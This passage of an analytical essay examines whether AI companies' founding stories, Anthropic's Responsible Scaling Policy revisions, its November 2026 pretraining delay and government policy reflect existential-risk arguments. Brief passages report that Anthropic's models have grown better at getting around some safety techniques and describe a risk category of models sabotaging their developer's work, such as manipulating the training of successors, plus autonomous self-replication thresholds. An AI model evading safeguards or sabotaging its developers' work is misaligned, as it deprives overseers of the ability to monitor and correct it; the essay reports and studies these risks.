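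If a machine had the aims Bostrom predicted, it would be as dangerous at OpenAI as at Google, unless OpenAI were better at alignment. His argument therefore gives little reason to prefer one owner to another. Fear of a monopoly does give such a reason, and it leads much more directly to founding a competitor.

Musk's later account also centres on Google. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI exists because Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life, when Musk raised the risks of AI in 2015. Musk testified 11 years later, while seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and OpenAI's lawyer attributed the lawsuit to "sour grapes". The emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit.

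In January 2016, Musk and Sutskever came close to using an explicit argument directly to decide how open OpenAI should be. A correspondent had warned Musk that giving AI research away might increase the danger. Sutskever replied that the objection assumed that AI would improve very rapidly, in a "hard takeoff", and that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. If both were true, openness would help an unscrupulous group with enough hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. But Sutskever also valued openness for recruiting, and secrecy is useful to any company with rivals, so OpenAI's later secrecy doesn't show that the safety argument prevailed.

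### Money and the need to be in front

OpenAI's non-profit structure is the best evidence that the warning mattered at its founding. Ordinary ambition could explain starting an AI company, but people who mainly wanted to get rich would probably not have made it a non-profit. The mission also had commercial uses. Musk wrote in December 2015 that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent, and Brockman later called the moral high ground "our biggest tool".

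By 2017, OpenAI's founders had concluded that it could not stay ahead on donations alone. In July of that year, Sutskever wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed to have the best results every year, and he wanted to expand its cluster of specialised chips from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. OpenAI has since said that it changed its structure because it needed capital.

The founders also considered personal gain. Fortune (2026) quotes a private note that Brockman wrote in September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" That same month, he and Sutskever admitted to Musk that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions. Wanting to make AI safe by leading the field and wanting a billion dollars were both reasons to seek investors, so the decision to seek them can't show which motive was stronger.

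### Anthropic and the argument for building AI oneself

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he came to found Anthropic. He trained as a biologist and joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up medical research. By 2016 he was working on its risks, and that year he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents such as a cleaning robot that breaks things to finish faster. The paper mentioned misspecified goals in superintelligent agents, but said researchers could study accidents without invoking such extreme scenarios. He later worked at OpenAI, then left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021.

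Amodei's concern about safety was on record years before he had a company to promote, so Anthropic easily passes the timing test. Its link to the formal arguments is weaker, since the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" relies more on practical engineering problems than on Bostrom. Amodei also gave his account of the founding while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even so, the case that the company would not exist without the arguments looks stronger for Anthropic than for DeepMind, because Amodei already worked at a leading developer and scientific curiosity alone gave him little reason to leave.

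Stated step by step, Amodei's case for founding Anthropic has five premises, though he does not number them:

1. Many groups can build powerful AI, and no one can realistically stop them all.
2. The size of the risk depends on how developers build it.
3. A company run by people who take the risk seriously will build AI more carefully than its rivals.
4. That company can make its rivals more careful, especially if it is ahead of them.
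5. These benefits outweigh the harm of adding another strong competitor.

If all five hold, careful people should build AI and try to stay near the front.

Amodei supports the first premise by calling a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is a persuasive argument against one company stopping alone, but a less persuasive one against a halt that governments agree on and enforce. People also made the premise more true by acting on it. In his 2015 email, Altman named only Google as the company to beat. By 2026 the field also included OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, all started by people who had warned about the technology.

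The second premise fits the formal arguments fairly well, since Omohundro and Carlsmith both left room for developers to reduce the risk. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. But careful development helps only if developers can find methods that work in time. He believes they can, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He does not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion, so that assurance is hard to test.

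The third premise is especially hard for outsiders to check. Founders who trust themselves more than their rivals will find it convincing whether or not they are careful. It also has to stay true for years, while the company raises money and competes for customers.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls the mechanism behind the fourth premise a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would adopt a responsible practice, and competition for staff and customers would push other companies to copy it. He stresses that the term doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Published safety techniques and risk analyses are also meant to spread good practice.

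Some events fit this account. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks for managing dangerous capabilities after Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Three years later, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Later that month, Anthropic and five other companies signed a White House accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators. But the accord followed a series of alarming safety failures, so companies might have agreed to it without Anthropic's example. Publishing a similar policy is also much easier than following it, and Amodei's only evidence about recruitment is his own recollections.

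The fifth premise is the most doubtful. Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can exert some of this influence without leading. This weakens the case for leading, because a follower might get part of the benefit while accelerating the field less.

OpenAI's launch shows how a new entrant can speed up the race, even one meant to make AI safer. Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind planned huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. This bidding war for researchers began before OpenAI had published anything. Seven years later,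 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a much larger race.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the fifth premise requires. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent without the careful company. Rivals copy the company's precautions, which cuts the risk by a quarter, to 15 per cent. But its presence also leaves everyone less time for safety work, which raises the risk by a third, back to 20 per cent. The company has then done no good overall. Whether a real company does better depends on the size of these two effects, which nobody has measured, although formal models of races identify some conditions that matter.

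Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates its strategy, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those sacrifices are evidence for the third premise, that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but not for the fifth, because a careful company can still make the whole field move faster.

### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly rejected its reasoning. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not properly absorbed the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first"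 because they trusted no rival to act as responsibly.

In reply, Hubinger agreed with Coxon and estimated the risk of extinction at more than 10 per cent. He kept his job after also saying, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) interprets the exchange as a trap in which everyone involved believes in the risk but nobody believes they can stop alone. On this reading, Coxon decided the reasoning no longer justified staying, while Hubinger decided it still did.

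In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would later make companies cut corners. This is an objection to the third premise. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan casts doubt on whether careful development will be enough, but someone who thinks a plan is still possible can reasonably want to work on it where the most capable models are.

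Both men acted against some of their own interests. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no solution to its central problem while the company was preparing to sell shares. This makes it more likely that they believed what they said, but it doesn't show that the 10 per cent figure is accurate. Agreement among Anthropic's staff is weak evidence that its strategy is right, since people who reject the strategy are less likely to join or stay.

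Amodei did not dispute the warning either. He told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post critical of Amodei's response. They differed over the remedy, as Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary. Amodei rejects a pause, meaning a complete stop in training more capable models, and prefers pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

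### Is the warning a commercial strategy?

Several leaders of AI companies have signed a warning about extinction from AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute lists Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and two co-founders of xAI among the signatories. In 2024 Musk estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI going "bad".

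*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, argues that warnings about existential risk serve AI companies' interests. From 1953, tobacco executives delayed regulation by saying that the harm needed more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead exaggerate a future harm, which makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies that build AI can control it.

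Kayser-Bril's main evidence is a sequence of events in 2023. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed one. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks executives more likely noticed the power of the story and used it.

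The sequence is suggestive, but timing alone doesn't prove motive. Von der Leyen could have believed the warning and also wanted lighter rules for European companies. Executives who ignored the moratorium could have sincerely supported it but expected their rivals to carry on. The strategy also can't explain where the warnings came from, because Musk and Altman made theirs before OpenAI existed, years before the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021.

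If talk of extinction reliably protected profits, we would expect more of the industry to use it. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said that the biggest risk "could be missing out", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed concerns about existential risk as "complete B.S." A defender of the thesis could reply that the strategy suits only companies that sell themselves as unusually careful. That is plausible for Anthropic but less so for the industry as a whole.

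Most of the available evidence goes against another implication of the thesis, that executives should be calmer in private than in public. Brockman told Musk in a 2018 email that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Coxon wrote that senior people soften their language for the press and express fear privately. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said that more senior employees are more concerned.

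Altman's record is the best evidence of opportunism. In 2023 he spoke of "lights out for all of us" and urged senators to introduce federal licensing. By 2025 he was calling the transition to superintelligence "impressive but manageable" and telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, or found the warning inconvenient as his company grew. Either way, he toned down the warning just when he was opposing regulation, whereas under Kayser-Bril's thesis we would expect him to emphasise it.

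### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It leaked in September 2026 and became public on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the prospectus's section on risks runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent. A company seems to have little to gain from warning potential shareholders that its product could be catastrophic for humanity.

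Anthropic may have had more to lose by leaving the warning out, however. Investors can sue a company that hides a risk it knows about, and Amodei had already given a high estimate of the risk in public. Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted the warning in the prospectus even if they thought he was wrong. The State of AI, a news site, points out that talk of existential risk had long been a low-risk way for Anthropic to stand out, until it had to state the risk in a filing that its officers and directors sign. The warning did not obviously hurt Anthropic's prospects either, since the leaked version of the prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion.

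The details are more informative than the headline warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic admits its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques and that it may become less able to measure their alignment. Mills quotes another admission, that capabilities may advance faster than the company can develop safety measures. A company that only wanted to advertise its models' power would have no need to disclose that it might lose the ability to tell whether they are aligned.

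Chakravorti (2026) objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. This focus is expected in a document whose legal purpose is to inform investors, and it limits how much readers can infer from the filing about the company's concern for the public.

Company leaders can believe warnings about AI risk and still use them selectively. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is developing safeguards that governments do not yet require. A cynical executive would oppose the audits to protect profits, but a sincere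 one might also oppose them if she thought the safest outcome was for her own company to lead and expected the audits to slow it down more than its rivals.

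## Have companies kept their promises to stop or slow down?

Stopping is a much harder test than an outside audit of whether company leaders act on the danger they describe. An audit requires a developer to give up some time and secrecy, but a developer that stops could lose its place in the market.

### The 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every leading developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, but it cited formal arguments about existential risk,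 including Bostrom's book and Carlsmith's report.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. No leading developer announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model, and Musk launched xAI in July.

OpenAI may have met the letter's literal terms for a while, because Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he criticised the letter and did not say OpenAI was waiting because of it. Developers often spend months preparing for their next large model, so OpenAI would probably have waited anyway.

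Company leaders' public statements have since moved closer to the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and that Hassabis has said he would support a pause. All three said that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause. The condition isn't unreasonable, since the 2023 letter also asked for everyone to stop together, but it means that a company that endorses a pause doesn't have to act until its rivals agree.

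### How an if-then commitment works

In September 2023 Anthropic took a different approach in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. It did not promise to stop on a particular date. It promised to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reached a stated capability. Promises of this form are if-then commitments. For biological weapons, the commitment had four steps:

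1. Anthropic set a capability threshold, in this case enough biological skill to help people create dangerous weapons.
2. It specified the safeguards that a model above the threshold would need, and named the package AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The package covered both misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who had the weights could run the model without any restrictions.
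3. It tested its models as they grew. At first it did so every three months, or sooner if effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, had quadrupled.
4. If a model was about to cross the threshold and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause its development and release until they were.

People who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree on a commitment like this. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand can sign because she expects the dangerous capability never to appear, while someone who puts it at one in five can sign because he expects it soon. Such a commitment also suits sceptics who want demonstrations before they act. But a company can make the promise now without giving anything up until later, so the promise is weak evidence that the company will keep it.

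Anthropic defined the early levels in detail and left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, intending to fill them in as it learned more. In a post explaining its latest rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it recognised from the start that it would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It hoped that by then the danger would be obvious and governments would help.

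The pause was also less firm than it looked. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. The first version let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

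### What other companies promised, and what they said about rivals

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both link dangerous capabilities to safeguards in roughly the way Anthropic did. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with policies of this kind.

These companies also said their commitments might depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others in the field adopted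 similar protocols.

The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had retreated from its own. They also questioned who could order a halt. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

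Each exception looks reasonable on its own, since holding back a model adds little safety when an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But if every developer may relax its standards when another one does, a single careless company can release all the others from their commitments.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. Anthropic had previously called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version does not contain that language. Anthropic gives three reasons for the restructuring.

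First, capability tests turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway as a precaution, but found it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act on evidence that its own staff found inconclusive.

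The second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would prompt governments to act, but says policymakers have instead put competitiveness and economic growth first.

The third reason is that companies may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The highest of the research organisation RAND's security levels for protecting model weights, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND describes it as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have made the higher levels in its own policy easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

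The third reason is the most important, and also the most awkward for Anthropic. An if-then commitment matters most when the safeguard is missing, because that is when the company has to stop. If some safeguards are impossible, the old policy implied a long pause. To reject that conclusion, Anthropic needs the further premise that its own pause would do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.0, argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei gives essentially the same argument for founding the company.

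Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. This means Anthropic withdrew the promise before any model had reached a threshold without the required safeguard, so it did not break the promise by carrying on without one. Nobody can know whether it would have paused, though Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely.

### What replaced the promise

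Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 only recommends that the industry adopt security at RAND's level SL4, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. The previous version presented an equivalent standard as Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models.

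It also introduced two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. If the explanation relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks anyway, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

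The only remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors. The appendix describes three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
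| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all a few months from building a highly capable model. One rival has excellent safeguards and the other has almost none. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, so the first promise doesn't apply. The second doesn't apply either, because one of the rivals is careless. Anthropic might have to copy an easily adopted safeguard from the careful rival, but it would not have to wait. A pause would probably matter most in this situation, which resembles the current market. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*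 (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's November essay in which he writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times between April and July 2026. The changelog in version 3.4 (2026) shows that the company partly softened its retreat. Since version 3.1, the appendix has stated that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the table doesn't cover. The company described its April changes as mostly clarifications. A promise to consider pausing restores little of what Anthropic had removed, because it leaves the decision entirely to the company.

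Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. But Anthropic also weakened its promise to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who hold its regular internal clearance. Since July, it has only been required to share them with 200 employees, and the others see a version with some material removed. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth.

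The threshold for automated AI research has changed the most. Under the previous policy, if a model could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to show in detail how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, the threshold was met only if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress had roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly included automation. Anthropic also clarified that steady overall progress would not count, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI.

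Anthropic says the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met, and that decision determines whether the first two promises in the appendix apply and when a heavily redacted Risk Report must go to an outside reviewer.

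### Was it better to drop the promise?

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not provide a safeguard. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they think was preferable. They also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt.

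They still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a public scandal. Now Anthropic can admit to high risk and defend the release in a Risk Report, which will attract much less attention. A pause would also have been a credible signal to governments that the danger was serious. They add that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pause was binding.

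The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, and one judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other companies may well use the retreat as an excuse, but it can't explain every weakened promise, because OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months before version 3.0. Anthropic's own broader escape clause was older still, and the promises had been weakening for more than a year before Anthropic removed the most prominent one.

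Honesty is a real advantage of the new policy, but it doesn't make up for the loss of a constraint, because a company can publish its reasons for proceeding and still proceed. The strongest point in Anthropic's favour is that the old constraint was already conditional, so the rewrite removed less than its critics suggest. Williams and Freund's best criticism is that if only collective action can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should be campaigning harder for regulation. By November 2026 Amodei was doing more of this. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, which would impose an if-then commitment on everyone by law.

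### The delay of November 2026

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than was then in place. It would use the delay mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. He said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. OpenAI's halt, by contrast, followed an incident in July.

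Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay in releasing the model if it isn't satisfied by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one.

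Research continues while one training run is delayed, so this is pacing rather than a pause, despite the headlines. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI might speed up its own development. The group calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which it thinks is a slight underestimate. In its model, the waiting periods have a larger effect than this delay, provided companies keep to them the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

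| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A six-week delay can shrink to a few days because researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use them when training starts. The estimates come from a speculative model, and Lifland warns that those for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The group favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it has reason to find small measures inadequate. Still, its figure would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for the net delay to reach even a month.

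Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" is compatible with the group's estimate, because he is comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while the group is measuring how much extra time the world gets. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay could use up half its lead but hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished training one set of models and would use the delay to refine them, as it might have done anyway. Moving more than 100 people off model-building is harder to explain this way. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as expensive. However, that was a single day's trading, and it may also have reflected other news, such as rumours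 that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in code-breaking.

Criticism may have influenced the decision too. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement on the risks the company was taking. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed it within a week, according to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). But Anthropic had planned to start training in November, so it may have decided on the delay before the statement appeared.

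### How independent reviewers score the companies

The latest edition of the AI Safety Index, from July 2026, came out before the delay. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. Each company's overall score is an average across the six areas, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table compares five of the companies' scores with those from a year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

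| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C− | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause, yet all four scored slightly higher than in 2025. The indicators changed between the editions, so small differences in score mean little. More importantly, the overall score is a poor measure of whether companies keep their promises, because a company can raise its average by publishing more documents and commissioning more tests while giving up its most demanding promise.

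The institute relies mostly on public information and can't verify what companies report about themselves. It also campaigns on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One is Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter. A panel of sceptics would probably give less weight to existential safety. The finding about promises to pause depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

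### Which promises changed what companies did

The safeguards against biological weapons are the best example of a promise that worked. In May 2025, 20 months after publishing the policy, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for its most capable models. It could no longer rule out that they had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that they had. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers, programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic says some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

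The policy came before the safeguard and specified it, so the case passes the tests of documentation and timing. It is less certain that the policy changed what Anthropic did. Helping someone carry out an attack could ruin an AI company, so Anthropic would probably have built some kind of filter anyway. The claim that the policy made the filters better comes from Anthropic itself. But the policy made the filters a condition of release, which plausibly explains why they were finished on time.

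Anthropic narrowed even this promise in the same month that it activated ASL-3, so that the security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting around the model's restrictions, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights added little to the risk. That may be right, but a requirement does little to constrain a company that can change it days or weeks before having to meet it.

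Anthropic could meet the biological standard on its own, at what it calls a reasonable cost. Its promise to pause had no such limit on cost, and Anthropic dropped it. The biological safeguards address misuse, whereas the formal arguments are mostly about loss of control.

The threshold closest to those arguments was among the first that Anthropic relaxed. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to copy itself, acquire resources and survive without human help. These abilities are close to the drives Omohundro described. In October 2024, Anthropic made the threshold a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically trigger the safeguards. It had concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require ASL-3.

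Version 3.0 addressed the subject again, adding a category for models that could sabotage the company's own work, for instance by manipulating how it trains their successors. For this category, Anthropic promises to report on its models' capabilities, its monitoring and the level of risk. It expects to be able to argue that its models won't carry out such sabotage, but it doesn't guarantee this or promise to stop if the argument fails.

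## How far have the arguments reached governments and the law?

Laws can hold companies to commitments they might otherwise withdraw when they become inconvenient. Because laws also bind a company's rivals, they could remove the main reason companies give for continuing, which is that their rivals would continue without them. Since 2023, official texts in London, Brussels, Beijing, Sacramento and Washington have used the language of existential risk. Most of these texts call for tests and reports, and few limit what anyone may build.

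### The extinction statement in London

The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 proposes no policy and does not explain how AI would cause extinction. People who disagreed about both could therefore sign it, and politicians could easily quote it. But a politician who quotes it is relying on the signatories' authority and may never have come across the arguments behind it.

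Six days before the extinction statement was published, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The official account of the meeting lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the statement and said that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said that people did not need to lose sleep over this yet, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Instead, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test models.

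Sunak's appointments link his government to the arguments more directly than his speech does. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce that became the institute, had called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay two months before his appointment. The taskforce's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in a fashionable technology, so he might have founded a testing body even without the arguments, though it would probably have spent less time on loss of control.

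In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and possible catastrophic harm, but not extinction, and it is not binding. Several companies separately agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet done so, though Anthropic and OpenAI did later that year. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests the models, has no power to stop a release.

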